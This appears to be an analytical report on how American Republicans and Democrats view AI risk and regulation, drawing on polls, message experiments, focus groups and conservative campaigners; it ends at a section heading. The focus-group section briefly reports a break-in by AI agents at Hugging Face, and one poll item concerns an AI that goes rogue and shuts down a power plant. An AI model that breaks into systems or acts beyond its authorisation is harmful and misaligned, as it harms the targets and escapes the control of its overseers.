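In September 2024, YouGov found that 83 percent of Kamala Harris's supporters wanted more regulation of the AI industry, compared with 66 percent of Trump's, according to a list of polls kept by Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for such rules. Of the 40 industries YouGov asked about, AI was the one Trump's supporters most wanted to regulate, although he had already promised to repeal Biden's order.

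The best evidence of a trend comes from Fox News, which has a Democratic and a Republican firm run its polls together and has asked voters more than once how worried they are about AI. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 63 percent were extremely or very worried in December 2025, up 7 points from two years earlier. Worry rose 10 points among Democrats and 11 among independents, so it must have risen by less than the average among Republicans, but Fox described the increase as widespread and mentioned no group whose worry had fallen. The gap between the parties seems to have opened mainly because Democrats became more worried.

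In February and March 2026, pollsters at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) stressed that majorities in both parties said "too little", but the share was 77 percent among Democrats and only 53 percent among Republicans. Most of the other Republicans said "about the right amount", and just 7 percent said "too much". By June and July, the share saying "too little" had risen to 58 percent among Republicans and 80 percent among Democrats, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). With about 500 Republicans in each wave, their 5-point rise could be chance, but there is no sign that Republican support for more regulation fell.

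The wording probably exaggerates the disagreement about AI. In 2026 "the government" meant Trump's government, so a Democrat could answer "too little" because he disliked the president, while a Republican who gave that answer was criticising his own side. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, but 57 percent of MAGA supporters were confident in it. Some of the Republicans who told Annenberg that regulation was about right may have trusted Trump to handle it.

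The partisan gap shrinks when a question leaves out the government's record. In May 2026 Fox asked 1,002 voters whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose protecting the public. But about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. The extinction statement called for making the risk a global priority, and on this evidence the word "global" may have put off more Republicans than the word "extinction" did.

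Advocates tend to emphasise the questions on which the parties agree. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on a poll in June 2026, called partisan differences "negligible" and found that voters preferred compulsory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg, unlike the institute, have no stake in the result. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that left-right ideology did not predict support for regulating AI, while the belief that AI was risky did. However, only 2,012 respondents were American, and an American party gap could easily disappear in a seven-country average.

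Polls about preemption show how much a sponsor's wording matters. Building America's Future, a group that wanted a national standard, commissioned a survey of 1,000 registered voters in December 2025. It found that 53 percent preferred one national standard and 33 percent preferred to let each state set its own, and Trump voters also favored the national standard by double digits (Reyner, *Fabrizio Poll*, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 people around the same time and found that 62 percent thought states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and at home (Toscano and Stone, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, 2026). The two results are compatible, because a voter can want a strong national standard and still want states to act while Congress has passed nothing.

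### Before and after the "hoax" posts

In a mid-September 2026 post, Trump called fears about AI a "Hoax" by the "Radical Left" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, 2026). If Republicans take their views from party leaders, their fear of AI should have fallen soon afterwards.

Republican voters were already less fearful of AI than Democrats. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 28 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats were "very concerned" about AI. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" narrows the gap, to 78 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no party difference in the share who saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Republicans and Democrats thus differed mainly in how strongly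 they worried. Also in March, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about a technology ending the human race, though the question did not name AI.

Politico's poll ran from 13 to 15 September, around the time of Trump's posts, so it could have caught only the first reaction. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent of people who voted for Trump in 2024 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the same share as among Harris voters. Harris voters were more likely to choose the next level down, a "significant" risk, at 26 percent compared with 17 percent of Trump voters. Trump voters were divided on pausing AI development, with 44 percent in favour and 40 percent against. A pause may go further than many people want, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)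 reported that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

Three later polls give figures by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers 18 to 21 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll published in early October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

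| Date | Pollster and sample | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | Concerned about AI | 60% (Biden voters) | 70% (Trump voters) |
| July 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, an advocate; 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten human existence | 75% | 78% |
| September 2024 | YouGov | More regulation of the AI industry | 83% (Harris supporters) | 66% (Trump supporters) |
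| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,330 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll; 1,397 adults | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| May 2026 | Fox News; 1,002 voters | Protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% |
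| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center; 1,320 adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Published July 2026 | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Public First for Politico; 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% (Harris voters) | 61% (Trump voters) |
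| 13–15 September 2026 | The same poll | Pause AI development | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) |
| 18–21 September 2026 | The Economist and YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| October 2026 | Associated Press and NORC | AI is developing too fast | About three-quarters | About half |
| October 2026 | ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

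The gap in general worry was 21 points in March and 24 in late September, but the pollsters worded their questions differently, so this is no clear sign of change. The answers about extinction are more suggestive. In Politico's poll, 34 percent of Trump voters and 43 percent of Harris voters saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity. A few weeks later, 24 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats told ABC's pollsters that the risk of extinction was high. The Democratic figure was about the same, while the Republican figure was 10 points lower, as one would expect if Republicans had followed Trump. But one poll asked about "significant" risk and the other about "high" risk, and Trump voters are not quite the same group as people who call themselves Republicans.

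Comparing 2023 with 2026 is harder still. Many people who think AI could eventually threaten humanity would not call the risk high, so Republicans' fear did not collapse from 78 to 24 percent. But which party was more worried did change. In 2023 Republicans were as worried as Democrats or slightly more so, while in every 2026 row of the table the Democratic figure is higher, though by only a point in Wisconsin. However, equal shares of Trump and Harris voters told Politico's pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

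The few questions that pollsters repeated don't show Republicans losing interest in the danger, as we would expect if partisan coding explained that reversal. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 38 to 36 percent among Republicans and from 45 to 41 percent among Democrats, while slightly more people in both parties wanted regulation. Other questions suggest growing wariness. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025, according to an Associated Press poll cited in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans still trusted AI more than other party groups did, but their trust had fallen from 41 to 35 percent in a year, the largest drop of any group. Republican voters may have been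 slower to become alarmed because their party held the White House and praised the industry. There is little evidence that warnings of extinction made them less concerned.

### The dangers Republicans take most seriously

Extinction ranks low among Republicans' fears. In the ABC poll, majorities of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, eliminate many jobs or leave people unable to make their own decisions, but only 24 percent saw a high risk of extinction. When Annenberg asked about AI's effects over the next ten years, 65 percent of Republicans expected harm to privacy, 57 percent to children's safety online and 50 percent to jobs. In the earlier wave of the Annenberg survey, 40 percent expected harm to American competition with China.

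An advocate looking for the largest Republican audience would therefore start with hacking, privacy or children. But Democrats also put extinction well below hacking and job losses. If conservatives disliked the subject for political reasons, the two parties should order these risks differently. It seems more likely that most people think extinction is less probable than hacking. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also found that 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own.

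Voters respond more strongly to loss of control when the harm is concrete. Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring major fines for AI companies. Seventy percent of voters chose persuading a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent chose an AI system that goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. Voters in the five Republican states they studied closely, including Florida and Utah, tended to favor penalties for such disasters more than voters nationwide.

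Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, but this does not seem to outweigh their caution about AI. In December 2025, Fox asked voters whether AI should be developed carefully, to manage the risks, or rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities of every group. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Most Republicans agreed on human control, though they were more likely than Democrats to stress China and economic growth.

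### Agreeing without caring much

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) surveyed 3,008 registered voters for The Argument, an online magazine, in late May and early June 2026. The survey measured both what voters believed about AI and its salience, the weight they gave it against other issues. Twenty-seven percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, which is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

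Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Some voters may also feel that they can't do anything about it. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

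The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, conceded when it announced its first poll that AI was less salient than other political issues because the technology had so far had only moderate effects. AI was a middling concern even among parents asked about their children. Of the parents Toscano and Stone surveyed, 38 percent worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, compared with 51 percent who worried about their health and 50 percent about crime.

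A legislator can safely ignore a popular position if few people will change their vote over it. A Republican voter who wants AI testing but cares most about immigration will still support a Republican who opposes testing. But companies that oppose a rule because it would delay their products follow it closely and can pay for lobbyists and campaign advertisements. The president can also threaten a legislator with a primary challenge like the one Inglis lost.

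Neither party had gained much from the issue. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 percent of voters said the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Eighty-four percent of Republicans chose their own party, so a Republican in Congress had little reason to fear losing these voters over AI.

Pollsters sometimes try to get around this by asking whether a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes. In an AI Policy Institute poll in January 2024, 71 percent of Republicans preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. Toscano and Stone found that Trump voters in strongly Republican states held support for preemption against Republican candidates, but advised taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt". Such questions make people think about AI alone, while in a real campaign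 they have many other reasons to choose a candidate. Exit polls come closer to showing what mattered to voters.

An issue can quickly become more important to voters when its dangers affect them directly. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls taken before the end of *Roe v. Wade* gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans. Data centres may already be having a similar effect. Between Annenberg's two waves in 2026, the share of Republicans who opposed a new data centre in their area rose from 39 to 54 percent, a much larger change than any in their views on regulation. House Republicans then helped to pass the bill on data centres' electricity costs, while Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill had still not received a vote.

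## Experiments that compare AI risk messages

Republicans polled in 2026 had been hearing about extinction, chatbots and data centres for years, and a poll can't show which of these shaped their answers. In principle, researchers can find out with an experiment that randomly assigns people to read different messages and includes a control group that reads none.

Tests of AI messages have measured concern (how worried people are), support for a particular law or programme, and willingness to act by signing a petition, giving money or contacting a legislator. Someone can find extinction terrifying and favour a law to prevent it but still do nothing, because one signature seems useless against such a danger. Advocates often don't distinguish between these outcomes. In two experiments with 14,779 people, chatbots persuaded many participants to sign real petitions, but the researchers found no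 evidence that larger changes in attitude went with larger changes in behaviour.

The claim about conservatives is mainly about support for policy, whereas the tests in which extinction did worst measured willingness to act.

### What backlash would look like

Suppose researchers ask people whether companies should have to let the government test advanced AI models before release. Some participants first read a warning about extinction, and the control group reads nothing. The table shows four possible results, all with invented numbers.

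| Invented outcome | Republicans in favour: no message, then extinction message | Democrats in favour: no message, then extinction message | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties warm to testing | 50%, 54% | 65%, 77% | The message persuades both, Democrats more |
| Only Democrats move | 50%, 50% | 65%, 77% | The message is wasted on Republicans |
| The parties move in opposite directions | 50%, 42% | 65%, 77% | Partisan backlash |
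| Both parties cool on testing | 50%, 42% | 65%, 57% | The message puts people off whatever their party |

The gap between the parties grows from 15 points to 23, 27 and 35 in the first three rows, but the message lowers Republican support only in the third. A researcher who looked only at the gap might conclude from each of the three that extinction talk polarises people. In the last row, the message lowers support among both Republicans and Democrats, and the gap doesn't change.

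A comparison between two messages can mislead in a similar way, because the less persuasive one may still raise support. Suppose 60 percent of Republicans backed testing after a message about children, 54 percent after one about extinction and 50 percent after no message. An advocate with time for only one message should choose the one about children. But the extinction message still raised support by four points, which nobody would know without the control group.

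Small samples make backlash hard to detect. With 100 Republicans in each group and support near 50 percent, the standard error of each group's percentage is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100, or 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7.1 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points. The hypothetical 8-point fall is well within that margin, and would need about 300 Republicans per group to barely reach statistical significance. Showing that Republicans and Democrats reacted differently is harder still, because that comparison involves four groups. With 100 people in each, its margin of error is nearly 20 points.

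### Messages that make people want to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The researchers surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages on six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the four researchers worked for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for AI regulation.

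The survey used maximum difference scaling, in which people choose between messages instead of rating each one. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a typical message about three times, alongside different messages each time. The method stops people from calling every message important, and it gives a fairly reliable ranking from a modest sample.

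Messages about jobs scored highest on average, closely followed by messages about children. The three messages about children varied least in score, so the exact wording seemed to matter less. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attributed this to "a security-oriented worldview".

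That last result is the most useful for anyone trying to reach Republicans, since a message about catastrophe can still appeal to Trump voters if it involves weapons. Much of the rest has little bearing on party. Maximum difference scaling only compares messages with one another, and there was no control group, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to act. Respondents were also judging what would move them, which people don't always know. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw job loss as a political matter. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

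Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why the extinction message does badly. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself feels unreal. They also engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own experience. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI. If they are right, the message should also do badly with Democrats. Its low rank in most groups fits that explanation better than a dislike specific to conservatives.

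Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, reached a similar result in March 2026 with a stronger design. It registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on its index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to one another, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

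Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. This could reflect a national difference, but it could equally reflect which messages were tested, because the American test had no environmental message and the British test had no separate message about children and chatbots. Extinction came last in both countries despite these differences, so it probably is a weak call to action.

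The British results also show that concern is a poor guide to action. According to The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates*, Social Change Lab found that people were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare. But environmental harms, which usually involve a particular local data centre, ranked first when people were asked what they would do. The network based its conclusion that warfare was the most likely cause of protest on people's level of concern.

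A British sample can't show how Republicans would respond. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, had budgeted for about 1,600 participants in American and British studies with eight conditions each. Even if all 1,600 had been American, each condition would have had 200 people, perhaps 80 of them Republicans. The margin of error for the difference between any two messages among Republicans would have been about 15 points.

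### Concern, and what people then support

Extinction messages do better in experiments that measure concern. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk distract people from harms AI is already causing. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, those stories raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

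This is good news for an advocate who wants to mention both extinction and teenagers' chatbots, since worrying about one apparently doesn't make listeners worry less about the other. But legislators have limited committee time, and the experiments can't show whether hearings on superintelligence displace hearings on child safety. An average across all participants could also hide Republicans and Democrats moving in different directions.

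Less careful tests find larger effects. *Effective AI Outreach*, which argues for educating the public about catastrophic risk, describes a pilot in which people spent about three minutes with such material. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. Participants can easily tell a researcher that the material worked, so their own accounts of how they changed are no substitute for a control group. The audience also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI was 70 percent after the event. People who choose to attend such a talk are hardly typical of Americans, let alone of Republicans.

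The views of Americans as a whole shifted much less in an older experiment. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI could improve lives and solve many problems. Others read that it would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a control group read neither. The researchers then asked about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it, and combined the answers into a score from 0 (against AI) to 4 (in favour).

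Support averaged 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 among people who read the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who read the optimistic sentence it averaged 2.59, a small but statistically significant difference from the warning group. Pictures made a difference only when combined with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the warning with images of the Terminator and the film villain Ultron, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the optimistic sentence with images of Siri and Alexa.

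The warning was a single sentence, and Bingaman and colleagues suggest that longer or repeated messages might have more effect. They also asked about AI itself, and a person can support AI research and still want rules for it. The result most relevant to the claim about conservatives is that one mention of the end of humanity barely changed the average American's view of AI. If it made Republicans more supportive of AI, it must have made Democrats less supportive by nearly as much.

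Some evidence suggests that worry about AI doesn't follow ideology. *Study Report*, a long article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans. Participants rated their concern about 16 possible harms after reading either a one-sentence definition of each or a longer description with examples. Neither general, social nor fiscal conservatism predicted overall concern.

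More conservative participants were slightly less worried about two of the harms, inequality (a correlation of -0.22) and bias and discrimination (-0.16). Travis M. found no meaningful correlation between conservatism and worry about the other 14, which included superintelligence, handing ever more control to AI, and armed drones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation. Still, if a description of superintelligence put conservatives off, it should have done so at least as strongly as a description of bias.

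The bias result makes a large set of experiments by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank on communication, more interesting. The institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans, of whom 7,867 took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. About 40 percent were Republicans or leaned Republican. Each experiment had a control group that read nothing, which a test for backlash needs.

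The institute, however, wanted people to understand bias in AI and to support measures against it. It didn't test warnings of extinction or messages about China, jobs or children's safety. All 12 messages in the second experiment mentioned harm to "Black, Brown, and low-income communities", and two in the third described a system rigged by the wealthy or by corporations. The institute asked about policies such as independent audits and a right to sue AI companies, and in the first experiment it also asked about a new federal department for AI. It reminded participants that some of these policies could raise taxes. One would expect these messages to set off partisan coding or solution aversion more than any others about AI.

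The results the institute published to support its advice measure understanding and combine all participants. One message compared AI to an echo of society's biases. Compared with the control group, belief that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75 percent higher among participants given the plain version and 6.5 percent higher among those given a version that also mentioned powerful people's interests. These results are useful to someone campaigning against bias, but the same message could have reduced Republican support for audits without changing either figure.

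Even a breakdown by party would have been imprecise, because too few Republicans saw each message. The second experiment divided 2,931 people among 12 messages and a control group, or about 225 each if the groups were equal, and the third had groups of about the same size. With around 90 Republicans per message, the margin of error would be close to 15 points for a yes-or-no question, though averages on a rating scale can be more precise.

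The University of Maryland gave a large sample of Americans arguments for and against banning lethal autonomous weapons. The case against a ban was that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons anyway, and the case for it was that the risk of the weapons getting out of control was too high. The arguments for a ban did better. In the end, 74 percent of participants, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats, favoured a treaty with an international agency to enforce it.

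Republicans there accepted both the danger of losing control of machines and a global remedy, after hearing a national-security argument against the remedy. They don't seem to reject arguments about out-of-control machines on principle. But killer drones are easier to picture than superintelligence, nobody told participants what Trump thought, and support had slipped from 81 percent in 2024.

In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judged packages of rules whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. This last preference was strongest for military AI. Republicans may not share it for AI in general, given what they told Fox News about acting independently, but the Maryland result suggests they may make an exception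 for weapons.

Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) asked why AI had not become a strongly polarising issue even though people expected it to transform the labour market. Their experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy measured demand for policy and signatures on real Change.org petitions. They found that people knew little about AI, were pessimistic about its effects on work and wanted a lot from government.

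### What conservatives made of the warnings

In 2026 the research firm Engagious tested AI safety messages on conservatives and liberals in separate focus groups of men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial up or down as they listened to show which passages pleased or annoyed them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

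In July the script warned of catastrophe and cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people should worry if the heads of AI companies do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Many versions of the extinction message cite the same three men, two of whom signed the 2023 statement.

Between the rounds, details emerged of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives in its script with a plain-language account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer sounded like fearmongering. Several people brought up films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, perhaps because the new script admitted that the subject sounded like science fiction.

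The August script began with familiar problems, including jobs, harm to children, data centres and privacy. It went on to Hugging Face, then to catastrophes caused by people using AI and by AI on its own, and finished with six remedies:

- federal tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a kill switch in case of crisis
- stronger export controls on chips
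- freedom for states to legislate if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly by the end. They liked specific measures better than "more regulation" as an idea, because they distrusted bureaucracy.

Participants in July had supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. So the executives' failed warning doesn't seem to have put conservatives off the policies, and a conservative could still come to support them out of concern about jobs or China. This is probably the best evidence so far that a Republican audience can be unmoved by an extinction warning without turning against AI safety policy. It also suggests that the warning had less effect than the executives hoped.

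Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get hold of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men objected that China would not restrain itself if America did. Most of those men then supported a binding international agreement, so concern about China did not always lead to a demand for faster AI development. Calling AI "dehumanizing" worked with both groups, but slightly better with liberals. The firm also tried an optimistic script against regulation, and participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy.

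Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or any dial scores, and focus groups are better suited to suggesting why a message fails than to measuring how often it does. The scripts for the two rounds differed in more than one way, and participants weren't randomly assigned to hear about Altman or Hugging Face, so the improvement can't safely be attributed to one change. Participants also didn't hear a party leader call the warnings a hoax, as Trump did the following month.

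### The speaker and the party label

The executives' failure with conservatives could mean that they were the wrong speakers, or that a prediction from anybody would have been too speculative.

Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, ran an online experiment in which Americans received messages about AI's energy use from different speakers. Negative messages increased support for regulating AI and reduced support for subsidising it, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. But few people see either as a party leader, so the difference between a scientist's effect and a Republican senator's might be much larger.

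The Institute for Family Studies compared more divisive figures in *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*. Voters agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. But the three men made different arguments, so voters may have been responding to the arguments rather than the speakers. The institute also campaigns for the side that voters favored.

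*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, to test whether partisans discount bad news about their own side. The outcomes included support for an immediate stop to the development and use of powerful AI. In a group of 1,477 people who strongly preferred the Republican Party, 41 percent favoured such a stop. On a scale from 1 (a strong focus on safety) to 7 (a strong focus on innovation), they averaged 3.14, somewhat towards safety.

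That design tests how people react to a party's misuse of AI, not to its support for a policy. Researchers could apply Cohen's method to AI by describing the same AI testing law to Republicans as Trump's, Biden's or no one's, and adding a warning about extinction to half of the descriptions. If the warning lowered support only for Biden's version, the problem would be the combination of the warning and Biden's name.

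### Five frames, three outcomes

The table summarizes these studies' findings for the five frames. "No conservative result" means none of the studies includes a separate finding for conservatives, Republicans or Trump voters on that outcome.

| Frame | Concern | Support for a policy | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Conservatives more worried than liberals about China's use of chips (Engagious) | Conservatives backed chip export controls as part of a package (Engagious) | Not tested; no conservative result |
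| National security | Worry about armed drones unrelated to ideology (Travis M.) | 75% of Republicans favoured a treaty against autonomous weapons (University of Maryland) | Weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
| Children | Widespread in focus groups (Engagious); no conservative result | Not tested alone; no conservative result | Second of six themes, and ahead of extinction across demographic groups (Trippenbach and colleagues) |
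| Jobs | Fourth of 16 worries, unrelated to ideology (Travis M.) | Substantial demand for government action in three countries (Boffa and colleagues); no conservative result | First of six themes in America, and ahead of extinction across demographic groups (Trippenbach and colleagues); 58 out of 100 in Britain (Social Change Lab) |
| Extinction | Stories raised concern about catastrophe (Hoes and Gilardi); conservatives unconvinced by company heads (Engagious) | Conservatives backed six measures with or without fear of catastrophe (Engagious) | Last of six themes, and worst or second-worst in most groups (Trippenbach and colleagues); 14 out of 100 in Britain (Social Change Lab) |

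Extinction messages look clearly worse only in the last column. An organiser who needs signatures or phone calls has good reason to lead with jobs or children, or perhaps with weapons when addressing Trump voters. For an advocate who wants a senator's vote on a testing law, the middle column is the relevant one, but most of its results for conservatives come from focus groups or from people who had all heard the same arguments. None of those results shows an extinction message reducing Republican support, though none is precise enough to rule out a modest fall.

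A direct test would assign each Republican to one of the five messages or a control condition, then ask all of them about the same law. To compare any two groups with a margin of error of 5 points, it would need about 770 Republicans in each group, or about 4,600 in all. The three FrameWorks experiments together had about 3,100.

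## Conservatives who campaign for limits on AI, and the arguments they use

Some conservatives who campaign for limits on AI talk first about children or jobs, while others warn that AI could wipe out humanity. One group gave that warning to Fox News viewers but talked to MSNBC viewers about jobs. If talk of extinction itself repelled conservatives, these campaigners would likely have learned to avoid it.

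These campaigners know their audience, and several of them persuade conservatives for a living, so their choice of arguments is at least an informed guess about what persuades them. But they aren't representative of Republicans in general, since a conservative who finds the subject ridiculous is unlikely to campaign about it.

### Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, spoke about AI risks at the National Conservatism conference in Washington in early September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including many who worked for the administration. JD Vance had made his name partly through speeches at earlier conferences. Miller published his text in *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025).

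He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all the humans who have ever lived, would ruin five things that national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with survival, saying that nobody understands how the best models work and that a person would need about 130,000 years to read aloud all the numbers inside one. He cited warnings from the heads of the major AI companies, put the chance that superintelligence would cause extinction at well over 50 percent, and compared building it to playing Russian roulette with the whole species.

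He then mostly set extinction aside. He said many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about it, because they find it too speculative or too distant. For the rest of the talk he assumed that humanity would survive.

He said that students already use AI to cheat, and that AI tutors would let the industry teach children the values of the Bay Area. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and would take every job, leaving whole families on welfare. He also said AI companions would spoil young people for marriage. He described most American developers as liberal atheists trying to summon a "sand-god" (silicon chips are made from sand).

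Much of this is moral reframing, in which talk of borders appeals to loyalty and talk of idolatry appeals to purity. But Miller didn't soften his proposals for his audience. He wanted governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, through strict regulation and treaties, and he wanted the public to treat its developers as traitors. He answered the objection that China would carry on by saying that the United States and China were racing off the same cliff and would both want to stop once they saw it.

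Miller described conservatives' reaction as indifference, and conservatives in Engagious's focus groups were just as unmoved the following summer. Opening with the subject would have been an odd way to recruit conservatives if Miller had found that it made them hostile.

Miller thought the talk was "pretty successful". He reported good questions, a lot of interest from conservative media and an interview with Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. This is his own account, and nobody measured whether he changed any minds. The other conference speakers he mentions talked about different dangers: Josh Hawley about unemployment, Mike Benz about censorship, and Rachel Bovard about transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits.

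The sharpest criticism came from people who shared Miller's fear. He had posted the text of his talk on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One reader, Kaj Sotala, said he had expected to applaud an appeal to conservative values, but found that much of the talk demonised everyone connected with AI, including much of the safety community. Miller had listed "rationalists", the community around LessWrong itself, among those who put their faith in superintelligence instead of God. Sotala feared that sympathetic listeners would now discount the people who knew most about the technical problem. Miller replied that moral stigma was the main form of social power available, and that technical safety work often served as cover for companies racing ahead.

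Sotala also worried that if conservatives came to hate AI as a leftist project, liberals might decide to support it. Miller answered that he wanted arguments suited to each group, such as the dignity of work for conservatives and economic inequality for liberals. That makes sense when only the intended audience hears the speech, but it works less well when the speech is online, as Miller's was, and the other side can read it.

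### Bannon, Allen and the false god

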